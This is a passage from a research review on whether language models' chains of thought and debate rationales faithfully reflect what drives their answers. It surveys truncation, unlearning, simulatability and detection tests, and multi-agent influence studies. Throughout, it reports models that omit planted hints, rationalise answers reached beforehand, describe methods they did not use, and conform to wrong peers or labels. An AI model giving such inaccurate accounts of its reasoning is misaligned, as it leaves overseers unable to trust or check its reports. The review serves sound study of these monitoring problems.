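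They also found that redactions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and took this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. This inference is weak because a redaction that corrects a wrong answer has still changed the answer, so the redacted fact did matter and had been misleading the model. The comparison also rests on the 8 to 14 questions that each model originally got wrong, and the confidence interval excludes zero only for ChatGPT.

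The 10 percent figure is more informative, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that redacting one step at a time cannot show whether a step is unnecessary or repeats information that remains in the text.

### When does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Jia and Mu (2026) found in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that the result of such tests depends heavily on how hard the task is for the model. They took problems that a model had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, cut off the text after it, and had the model continue. In the triangle problem, this could mean changing the third side from 13 to 16 cm. A model that relies on the text will then answer 33. One that answers 30 has either ignored the error or corrected it.

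This table gives the percentage of continuations in which the model went on to a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent, so it followed errors more often where it was less accurate. The same was true within the knowledge questions, where the rate of following errors ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts.

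The columns are not directly comparable, because Jia and Mu at first inserted wrong numbers only into the school mathematics and wrong statements only into the other two sets. They then ran the missing combinations. Wrong statements in school mathematics misled Gemma 6.5 percent of the time, which is still low. Wrong numbers in a harder arithmetic task misled it 64.5 percent of the time. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8 percent.

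Some of the individual rates are too high. When two people relabelled a random sample of Gemma's continuations, the rate for hard reasoning fell from 44 to 24 percent, because the scoring program had marked some correct answers as wrong. The order of the three sets did not change. The gradient is also much weaker in the DeepSeek model, and Jia and Mu suggest that its reasoning training made it more likely to check its steps. All three models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and it is not known whether larger ones behave the same way.

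This test measures whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's reasoning. On an easy problem, the answer may not depend on the text even if the text accurately describes how the model solves such problems.

The steering matters in its own right for a multi-agent system. Jia and Mu note that an agent reading a subagent's reasoning is in much the same position as a model continuing from a step it did not write. Based on their evidence, the same mistake in a message might be harmless on an easy task but determine the outcome of a hard one.

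### Unlearning a reasoning step

A model can rebuild a deleted step from what it learned in training. Tutek and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by removing the step from the model itself. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the procedure. The tester takes one step from the chain of thought and retrains the model so that it becomes unlikely to produce that step, with a penalty for changing its other behaviour. The tester then asks the original question without allowing any chain of thought. If the answer has changed, the step counts as faithful:

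$$F = 1 \ \text{ if } \ M(x) \neq M^{(i)*}(x) \ \text{ for at least one step } i, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the original model's answer to question *x*, and $M^{(i)*}(x)$ is the answer after the model has unlearned step *i*.

A change in the answer is evidence that the model uses the knowledge in the step, but not that it needed to write the step down. The standard for a whole chain is lenient, because a chain with one relevant step passes even if its other nine are irrelevant. The test applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which excludes many of the problems where writing out the reasoning helps most. It also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot run it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

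### Changing a concept in the input

Testers may care more about ordinary influences on an answer than about artificial ones such as planted hints. Earlier researchers inserted single words into a question and checked whether the explanation mentioned any word that changed the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) extended this method to whole concepts. For example, a tester might change a patient's age throughout a medical record and leave the rest alone. If the diagnosis changes but the explanation attributes it only to blood pressure, the explanation has omitted something that mattered. The explanation is also unfaithful if it stresses age when changing the age has no effect on the diagnosis.

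The test can reveal a bias that nobody planted, provided the tester thinks to vary the right concept. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts interact. A model might react to age only in patients with chest pain, and a tester who varied age in patients without chest pain would find no effect. When the researchers applied the method of Matton and colleagues to records of breast-cancer patients, it also produced medically inconsistent cases, and a model's responses to impossible patients may not be a good guide to how it treats real ones.

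### Predicting what the model will do next

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, instead tests simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on other inputs. Suppose a model reads a patient's record, answers "no heart disease" and explains that the patient is young. An observer who sees only the answer must guess what the model will say about a similar but older patient, while one who also sees the explanation can predict that the answer may change. The tester then gives the model the older patient's record and compares both predictions with its answer.

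The researchers used seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast-cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about a car and pedestrians. They drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Most cases were real records, which avoids invented cases that describe impossible patients. The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and five language models acted as observers.

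If $A_0$ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ is their accuracy with it, then

$$\text{simulatability gain} = A_1 - A_0, \qquad \text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The normalized gain is the increase in observers' accuracy when they see explanations, divided by the largest increase possible. For GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.50 percent of the time without explanations and 82.05 percent with them, a gain of 9.55 points. The largest possible gain was 27.50 points, so the normalized gain is 9.55 / 27.50, or 34.7 percent.

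| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Gain (points) | Normalized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest) | 65.73 | 69.51 | 3.78 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest) | 70.37 | 81.19 | 10.82 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50 | 82.05 | 9.55 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00 | 81.38 | 7.38 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62 | 79.68 | 8.06 | 28.4 |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and a model with 4 billion parameters ranked first. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 were about a year old by December 2026, so these figures are not scores for the newest models.

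The normalized gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8 percent on diabetes but only 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent). All five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation in 5.8 percent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model. On the income questions, such failures were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. That pattern looks more like difficulty in describing complicated criteria than an attempt to hide a bias.

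A gain in prediction does not by itself establish that the model was describing its own reasoning, because any sensible explanation might help. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell, but not by much:

| Family | Own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
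| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model with no access to the original model's reasoning could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The headline gain overstates how much explanations reveal about the models that wrote them, although the original explanations may still be faithful, since two models may use similar criteria and describe them similarly. The remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points is small but consistent, and it is evidence against the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model has no access to the process behind its predictions. Part of the gain also came from observers predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without an explanation and 12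 to 20 percent of the time with one.

Unlike the truncation tests, this method can credit an explanation that had no influence on the answer. The researchers varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first. Mayne and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which requires only an accurate description of the reasoning, from causal faithfulness, which requires the text to have helped produce the answer. They expect explanatory faithfulness to matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A report written after a vote can have only explanatory faithfulness.

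The method has so far worked best on yes-or-no questions about tabular data, and extending it to free text is an open problem. The models also had no obvious incentive to deceive, so the results may not hold for a deceptive model.

### Can an explanation be faithful if it omits the hint?

The main dispute over these tests concerns planted hints. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer without further verification. They cite the hint experiments and chains that contain an error the answer does not reflect. For example, a model may write that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use 13 in the final sum without comment and answer 30. The written steps would give 33, so some computation outside the text must have produced the answer.

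One reason to expect gaps between a language model's explanation and its actual computation is that the model carries out many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined a rough estimate with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

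Their practical concern is that other researchers rely on chains of thought anyway. They collected 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and had GPT-4o classify the claims. In 21.7 percent of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain accurately describing the model's reasoning. The share was 40 percent among medical papers, though that is only 14 of 35.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint test mislabels incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text cannot include every influence on an answer, and it may describe some correctly while leaving out the hint. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80 percent of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. They then ran two other tests on those chains. In the first, replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in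 many settings, and in up to 60 percent in one. The second, an unlearning test, found at least one faithful step in half or more of the Llama-3.2-3B chains it could assess.

They also had each model answer the same hinted question 128 times. If *n* of the answers follow the hint and *c* of those come with a chain that mentions it, the chance of finding at least one mention in *k* attempts is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

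averaged over the questions. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at 16 attempts, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

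A model can score high on this measure even if it usually omits the hint. If 2 out of 10 chains mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.20 but faithful@5 is 0.78. A high score shows that the model sometimes discloses the hint, but a user normally receives only one explanation, which in this example would omit the hint 80 percent of the time.

Their last piece of evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the chain of thought from the part that bypasses it. They found that some of the effect passed through chains that never mentioned the hint, so these chains helped produce the answer. This is a problem for anyone using the text for oversight, because the hint can change the argument while the reader sees what looks like independent reasoning towards the hinted answer.

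The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Barez and colleagues require a chain to report only the critical causes, not every internal computation, and they acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful, and they also recommend using several tests. They still disagree about whether leaving out a decisive cause makes an explanation unfaithful or merely incomplete. Whichever word is used, a supervisor trying to find out what influenced a decision needs to know about the hint, while a student checking a derivation can manage without it.

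### Allowing for randomness

All of these tests compare answers from different runs, so they face the objection in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a single run is not conclusive evidence.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) took problems that a model had answered wrongly, added a hint to the correct answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. By the usual standard, all of these chains of thought are unfaithful. But when they asked the model the same questions once more without a hint, it solved 59 percent of them. In many of these cases, the model might have switched anyway, so there may have been no influence to disclose.

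Repeating the runs gives a better estimate of a hint's effect, but it does not show whether any particular explanation is faithful. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 12 of 20 runs without the hint and in 15 of 20 with it. The hint then accounts for roughly 3 of those 15 answers, and the tester cannot tell which 3 chains of thought should have mentioned it.

Randomness in a model's answers also limits how well an explanation can score in a simulatability test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated that even an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of only 77.8 percent. The measured gain was 35.6 percent, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

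### Detecting an unfaithful explanation in a single case

A user wants to know whether the particular explanation they received is faithful, which an average over thousands of questions does not show. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for testing methods that try to judge individual explanations. Four models answered questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions, and two experts labelled more than 1,000 of the resulting chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The experts looked for signs that the model was justifying a predetermined answer, or that its steps did not really connect to the question or the answer.

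Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the experts, like anyone rating an explanation, could judge only the text, and a smooth rationalization may leave no visible signs there. The experts agreed closely after discussion, which shows that they applied the same standard but not that the standard measures faithfulness.

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detection methods by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unfaithful chains a method finds with the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful. Prompting a language model to judge the whole chain usually worked best, with scores from 41.6 to 79.2. Scores were lower on chains from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on chains from the two smaller models, and the researchers concluded that stronger models produce unfaithfulness that is harder to detect. Some of this drop is probably because F1 tends to fall when unfaithful chains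 are rarer. On the mathematics questions, the judge's score fell from 67.8 for Llama to 41.6 for Gemini, but the score for random guessing fell almost as much, from 37.4 to 13.6.

In July 2026, Angdembay and colleagues re-examined the dataset and separated the right answers from the wrong ones. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. Assuming that wrong answers have unfaithful explanations scored 0.696. None of the automatic metrics did better, including step deletion, a check of whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and measures of the chain's logical structure. Only an LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) scored higher, with 0.782 on the full set of labelled chains.

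On right answers, the best metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67 and the judge scored 0.830. On wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance, and the judge fell to 0.679. In the version of the dataset that they analysed, 69 percent of the unfaithful chains led to wrong answers, so the metrics failed where most of the problem was. (The counts published by Shen and colleagues put this share at about 52 percent, so the exact concentration is uncertain.)

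The step-deletion metric did worse than chance. For a chain of *T* steps and an answer *a*, it is the average change in the model's confidence when one step is missing:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a \mid \text{chain}) - P(a \mid \text{chain without step } i)\big|$$

A high score is supposed to indicate faithfulness, but the chains that the experts called unfaithful scored higher on average. Used as intended, the metric ranked the chains correctly only 34.9 percent of the time. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem scores low because it recovers easily from a missing step, while a model that has built an argument around an answer it could not otherwise reach scores high because it depends on every step.

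This explanation fits the redundancy problem with deletion tests, but the labels could also be wrong, since the experts never saw the process either. The researchers found the same reversal on chains that followed a planted hint, whose labels came from an experiment rather than from readers. They acknowledge that this is only partial support, because they selected the comparison chains from problems the model could already solve. At the least, it is unsafe to treat a chain as faithful just because deleting its steps changes the answer.

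They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. For wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, where every metric had failed, a classifier scored 0.67. Its scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and combining the two gave a modest improvement over the judge alone. The classifiers found no clear signal in wrong answers from Qwen-2.5-7B. Like unlearning, this approach requires access to the model's internals.

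## Do the reasons that agents give each other change their conclusions?

A debate transcript or a chain of rationales explains an answer only if the reasons in it influenced that answer. Reading the transcript cannot show whether they did, because an agent that changes its answer after reading a peer's argument may have responded to something else in the message, or to the request to answer again. Researchers therefore run intervention tests, in which they change or remove part of what an agent reads and see whether its answer changes.

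Four studies from 2026 examine this question, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, sound rationales add almost nothing to accuracy, while in another, reasoning accounts for about two thirds of a peer's influence. All four measure how messages affect the agents that read them, but none measures whether a rationale faithfully reflects how the agent that wrote it reached its conclusion.

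### Changing only the rationale

Zhang and Wu (2026) studied a pipeline with three roles in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*. A retriever selects passages, a reasoner proposes an answer with a rationale, and a verifier reads the passages, answer and rationale, then returns a final answer and a yes-or-no judgment of whether the answer is supported. The 400 questions came from three datasets, and each required facts from more than one passage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted as both reasoner and verifier.

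Zhang and Wu ran the verifier on each question under five conditions, keeping the passages and the proposed answer the same: no rationale, the original rationale, a harmless paraphrase, a version with one key detail swapped, and a version that argued for a different answer. One swap made Fiorello La Guardia the mayor of Chicago instead of New York. Zhang and Wu use "faithful" to mean that a rationale agrees with the passages, which is evidence support.

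They measured two effects. If $A_i(c)$ and $S_i(c)$ are the verifier's answer and support judgment on question *i* under condition *c*, and *r* is the condition with the original rationale, then

$$\text{answer sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[A_i(c) \neq A_i(r)], \qquad \text{support sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[S_i(c) \neq S_i(r)]$$

The table gives both as the percentage of questions on which the verifier's output differs from its output with the original rationale.

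| Rationale | MuSiQue answer | MuSiQue support | HotpotQA answer | HotpotQA support | 2Wiki answer | 2Wiki support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| One detail swapped | 6.5 | 41.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 15.0 | 55.0 |
| Argues for another answer | 12.0 | 42.5 | 9.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 51.0 |

The original rationale hardly affected the verifier's accuracy. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 52.0 percent with the original rationale and 51.5 percent without any rationale, and on the other two datasets it was a percentage point lower with the original rationale. The effect was small partly because the verifier already had a proposed answer that it could repeat. When Zhang and Wu withheld the proposed answer on HotpotQA, accuracy was 68 percent with the original rationale and 64 percent without.

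Averages also hide some of the influence. Removing the rationale changed 14 percent of the support judgments on MuSiQue, but the share of answers judged supported moved by only one percentage point because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Rerunning the verifier on identical input changed 3 percent of these judgments, so most of the 14 percent was not noise.

Corrupted rationales had a much larger effect, changing 34 to 55 percent of the support judgments. This was partly due to the prompt, which told the verifier to check the rationale against the passages. With a "blind" prompt that asked only whether the answer was supported, corrupted rationales still changed 10 to 22 percent of the judgments, while paraphrases changed at most 2.5 percent. The verifier therefore responded to what the rationale claimed and hardly at all to its wording.

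### When a changed judgment is correct

Support sensitivity does not measure how often a verifier is wrong, because whether a rejection is an error depends on what the user needs. Suppose a proposed answer is correct but its rationale includes the false claim that La Guardia is in Chicago. The verifier should reject the pair if the user will receive both, but if the user wants only the answer, rejecting it discards a correct result. A single yes-or-no judgment does not show whether the verifier assessed the answer or the explanation.

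Zhang and Wu asked the verifier for separate judgments of the answer, the rationale, and the two together on the HotpotQA questions. When one detail in the rationale was wrong, the verifier accepted the answer in 90 percent of cases, but accepted the rationale in only 12 percent and the two together in 12 percent. So most of its rejections of the combination were because of the rationale.

A verifier can be wrong to leave its judgment unchanged. In an audit of 42 validly corrupted rationales, the verifier accepted 16. In another 13 cases, it rejected a correct answer because of the bad rationale. In the remaining 13, either the corruption had also affected the answer or rejection was appropriate. A person who did not know the verifier's decisions examined 10 corrupted cases that it had accepted and judged 9 of them unsupported or unclear. Zhang and Wu also found such errors in rationales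 that had not been altered, with 11 of 100 contradicting or misusing the evidence.

The effect varied greatly with the verifier. On HotpotQA, corrupted rationales changed 75 to 77 percent of the support judgments when the verifier was a Qwen model, 28 percent when it was Claude Haiku 4.5, and 2 to 8 percent when it was DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and Wu suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may work out the support directly from the passages. That protects it from false rationales, but it then barely reviews the explanation. Someone reading the log would see that the verifier received a rationale and returned an approval, and would probably assume that it had checked the rationale.

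In claim checking, the final answer is a judgment about whether the evidence supports the claim, so a bad rationale can directly affect it. On a set of scientific claims, corrupted rationales changed 34 to 45 percent of the final labels.

### Asking again, peers' answers and peers' reasons

Agents in a debate often have only the question and one another's responses, whereas a verifier has passages to check a message against. Debating agents may revise their answers just because someone asked them to reconsider.

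*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' reasons change each other's conclusions. Five GPT-4o agents independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. The study kept 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again in three separate calls. One call included only its own earlier answer, another also included the other agents' answers, and the last included their answers and their reasoning.

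| Result | Pairs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when asked again without any information about peers | 1,923 | 37.0 |
| Kept its answer when asked again, but adopted a peer's after seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 18.5 |
| Kept its answer in both of those calls, but adopted a peer's after reading the peers' reasoning | 487 | 9.4 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8 |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4 |

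More than a third of the agents' answers changed without any peer influence. In a transcript of the same debate, many of those changes would have appeared right after a peer's argument and looked like persuasion.

The 9.4 percent for reasoning is a rough figure because it covers only the switches that Hao and colleagues did not attribute to another cause. If an agent switched in all three calls, they attributed the change to re-asking, even if a peer's argument alone would have been enough. On the other hand, they made each call only once, so some of the 487 switches may have been random. In a separate check on science questions, three identical calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4 percent of comparisons.

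How often models change their answers when re-asked also depends on the wording and the model. On the science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when told to "answer this question again" and 16.7 percent when told to "reconsider". On each model's own set of disputed exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers when re-asked, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8 percent when it could see its peers' answers.

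Bare answers also influence models other than GPT-4o. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, averaged over 23 models, a single peer asserting a wrong answer reversed 11.2 percent of a model's correct answers on general-knowledge questions, and four such peers reversed 22.8 percent. When all four agreed, 83.6 percent of the abandoned answers changed to the option the peers had named, so the models were mostly adopting that option rather than just becoming confused.

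### Does the argument have to be a good one?

Reasons that change an answer do not necessarily improve it. Of the 487 agents that switched only after reading their peers' reasoning, 146 went from a wrong answer to the right one, 166 went from right to wrong, and 175 went from one wrong answer to another.

Hao and colleagues then tested which kinds of text make an agent adopt a wrong answer. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, told the agent that its previous answer was the correct option, and showed it one peer who favoured a wrong option. The peer gave only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added generic text that didn't help solve the problem (such as a claim that the option "fits the overall context of the question"), or gave a plausible but false argument about the question. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

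| Peer's message | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Answer with an assertion that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| False argument about the question | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The false argument was the most effective message for every model, which is evidence that the content of a peer's reasoning matters. But when the peer added text that looked like reasoning and contained none, the rate of adopting the wrong answer rose 13.4 points for GPT-4o and fell 12 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The messages also differed in length, which may account for some of these differences.

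GPT-4o's overall rates need particular caution because the "previous answer" it received matched its real one in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, its real answer was the option the peer was promoting, so adopting the peer's answer meant returning to its own. This inflates every rate in the GPT-4o column, but it does not obviously explain the differences between the rows.

### Measuring the share of influence due to reasoning

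Counting switches misses arguments that weaken an agent's answer without overturning it. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, therefore read the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. They used three small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) and 2,400 questions on knowledge, values and safety. If an agent previously answered *X* and a disagreeing peer answered *Y*, its leaning towards the peer is

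$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

A rise of 1 in *m* multiplies the odds of *Y* against *X* by about 2.7. Batra and colleagues measured *m* with the peers' full responses, with only their final-answer lines, with everything except those lines, and with no peer responses at all. The effect of each version, $\Delta$, is the difference between its *m* and the *m* without peers. The share due to reasoning is

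$$s_{\text{reason}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{reason}}}{\Delta_{\text{answer}} + \Delta_{\text{reason}}}$$

For Qwen, the answer alone raised *m* by 0.59 (multiplying the odds by 1.8), and the reasoning alone raised it by 1.31 (multiplying the odds by 3.7). The reasoning's share of the combined increase is therefore 1.31 / 1.90, or 69 percent. For Gemma, the share was 60 percent. When only values questions are counted, it was between 66 and 70 percent for all three models.

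A share is easiest to interpret when the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning add up to the effect of the full response. They nearly do for Qwen, where the full responses raised *m* by 1.95. For Llama, the sum was 0.69 less than the full effect, and for Gemma it was 0.43 more. In those two models, the answer and the reasoning change each other's influence, which the formula doesn't account for.

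Batra and colleagues removed the line that states the final answer, but an argument usually reveals its conclusion, so an agent could pick up the answer from the text without following the argument. Unlike Hao and colleagues, they did not compare these arguments with generic or false ones in this experiment. The 69 percent is therefore the share due to everything a peer wrote before its final line, and the share due to good reasons could be smaller.

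### Answers that agents reach before writing their reasons

After reading its peers' arguments, an agent writes its own reasoning before it answers. Batra and colleagues tested whether agents that changed their answers needed this new reasoning to do so. They made these agents choose an option immediately after reading the peers' messages, before writing anything. This is the truncation test used on single models, with the whole chain of thought cut off.

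| Model | Already at the new answer after reading peers (%) | Already at the new answer when reconsidering alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

In roughly half to two thirds of the cases where an agent changed its answer during debate, it already favoured the new answer before writing any support for it. Adding neutral filler text between the messages and the forced choice made little difference for Qwen, so the result does not depend on the agent having to answer immediately.

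This makes post-hoc rationalization likely in many debate turns but does not prove that the rationales are inaccurate. A peer's argument may have influenced an agent's answer as the agent read it, and the agent may then describe that argument correctly. That rationale would have explanatory faithfulness, even though writing it had no effect on the answer. In the remaining cases, the agent did not favour its eventual answer at the start, so the text it wrote may well have helped produce that answer.

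### The label on a message

Agents also respond to who supposedly wrote a message. A debate prompt contains an agent's own previous response alongside those of its peers. Batra and colleagues swapped the agent's response with a disagreeing peer's, so that each appeared unchanged under the other's label. Labelling a text as the agent's own moved *m* towards that text's answer by 0.75 for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma, which multiplies the odds by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed *m* by at most 0.03.

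For Qwen, that label had more effect than a peer's bare answer (0.75 against 0.59). So if an agent keeps its position and says its original argument was stronger, the explanation may omit an important cause. The agent might have preferred the peer's argument if the labels had been swapped.

Labels that distinguish one outside source from another seem to matter less. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), agents received an identical wrong draft on 64 questions that they could answer correctly alone. GPT-4o-mini answered 26.6 percent incorrectly when the draft was attributed to a teammate, 25.0 percent when it was attributed to an unverified tool, and 28.1 percent when it had no attribution. Without the draft, it answered 1.6 percent incorrectly. With a warning that the evidence takes precedence over the draft, the rate was still 25.0 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6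 showed the same pattern at lower rates. Differences of a few percentage points mean little with so few questions.

Claims about reliability are an exception. When Batra and colleagues changed a peer's described track record from poor to strong, *m* rose by 0.56 for Qwen, 0.88 for Llama and 1.91 for Gemma. Changing the peer's description from an ordinary member of the public to a tenured professor raised it by only 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79, respectively. Giving weight to a good record is sensible, but an explanation that credits only the peer's argument would omit the record's influence.

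### Debates about opinions

Most of these experiments use questions with right answers, so an agent can change its mind by noticing an error. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 50 survey questions on political and social issues, which have no right answers. Two or three agents gave their opinions separately and then replied to one another. For each reply, Qian told the agent to be friendly and seek common ground, told it to be hostile and stress-test every position, or gave it no instruction about tone.

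With each reply, the agent also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current answer to the survey question. Its peers received only the reply, so Qian could use five measures to compare what the agents told each other with the positions they reported privately.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement that the agent reports with the peer's message | Strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of friendly replies and 9.5 to 19.3 percent of hostile ones |
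| Agreement that an LLM judge finds in the text of the reply | Same label as the agent's own in 81.8 to 92.2 percent of replies |
| Change in the agent's option after a turn (two-agent debates) | 4.1 to 5.2 percent of turns |
| Average probability of the option the agent already held, from one turn to the next | 92.1 to 95.5 percent for Qwen3.8-27B; 96.3 to 96.9 percent for Inkling |
| Agent's option at its last turn compared with its initial one | Unchanged in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons |

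The tone instruction largely determined how much the agents appeared to disagree, but their answers barely changed. This held for committees built from one model, from one family of models, and from three developers' models. A summary saying that the agents "reached agreement after a vigorous debate" could therefore describe the transcript accurately and still mislead readers about how much the debate changed the agents' answers.

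One explanation is that the agents had little to argue about. Even without a tone instruction, they strongly agreed with 64.7 to 92.4 percent of the messages. Qian therefore privately instructed one agent to oppose its peer's conclusion. The share of the peers' replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7 to 76.0 percent, but the peers changed their option in only 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction.

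The arguments did affect the agents' commitment to their reasons. Qian asked Qwen3.8-27B to rate its earlier statement from 1 to 7 after reading either a peer's argument or neutral filler of about the same length. When both agents leaned towards disagreement, the average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. An argument can also change an agent's reasons without changing its conclusion. In a debate about whether university matters more for boys than for girls, Inkling (a model from Thinking Machines) accepted a peer's point that university itself is not a fundamental right. It revised its statement but continued to "completely disagree" that university matters more for boys.

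Agents rarely changed their chosen option, and when they did, it was mostly after conceding to a peer. Agents that reported strong agreement with a peer's criticism switched in 55 to 100 percent of cases across committee types, though each type had 20 such cases or fewer. In one debate, GPT-5.6 Terra first answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling objected that the survey question was really about whether to condemn gay people and their relationships. Terra called this persuasive and changed its answer to "morally acceptable".

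That looks like a reason changing a conclusion, and Qian treats it as one. But nobody reran the turn with Inkling's answer and no argument, so the cause is unconfirmed. The procedure also partly creates the link between conceding and switching, because each agent wrote its reply and agreement label before choosing an option, and the prompt required the choice to be consistent with the reply.

### Why the results seem to conflict

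Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing shifts in probability with changed answers. Suppose an agent gives its own answer *X* a probability of 80 percent and a peer's answer *Y* 20 percent. Given the effects that Batra and colleagues measured for Qwen, seeing only the peer's answer would raise the probability of *Y* to about 31 percent, and seeing only the reasoning would raise it to about 48 percent, so the agent would still favour *X* in both cases. Seeing the full response would raise it to about 64 percent, and the agent would switch to *Y*.

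If the agent had started at 95 percent for *X*, the full response would have lowered that to about 73 percent without changing its answer. Qian's agents typically gave the option they held a probability above 90 percent. They were different models, so the numbers do not transfer exactly, but an argument could have shifted their probabilities considerably without changing their choices.

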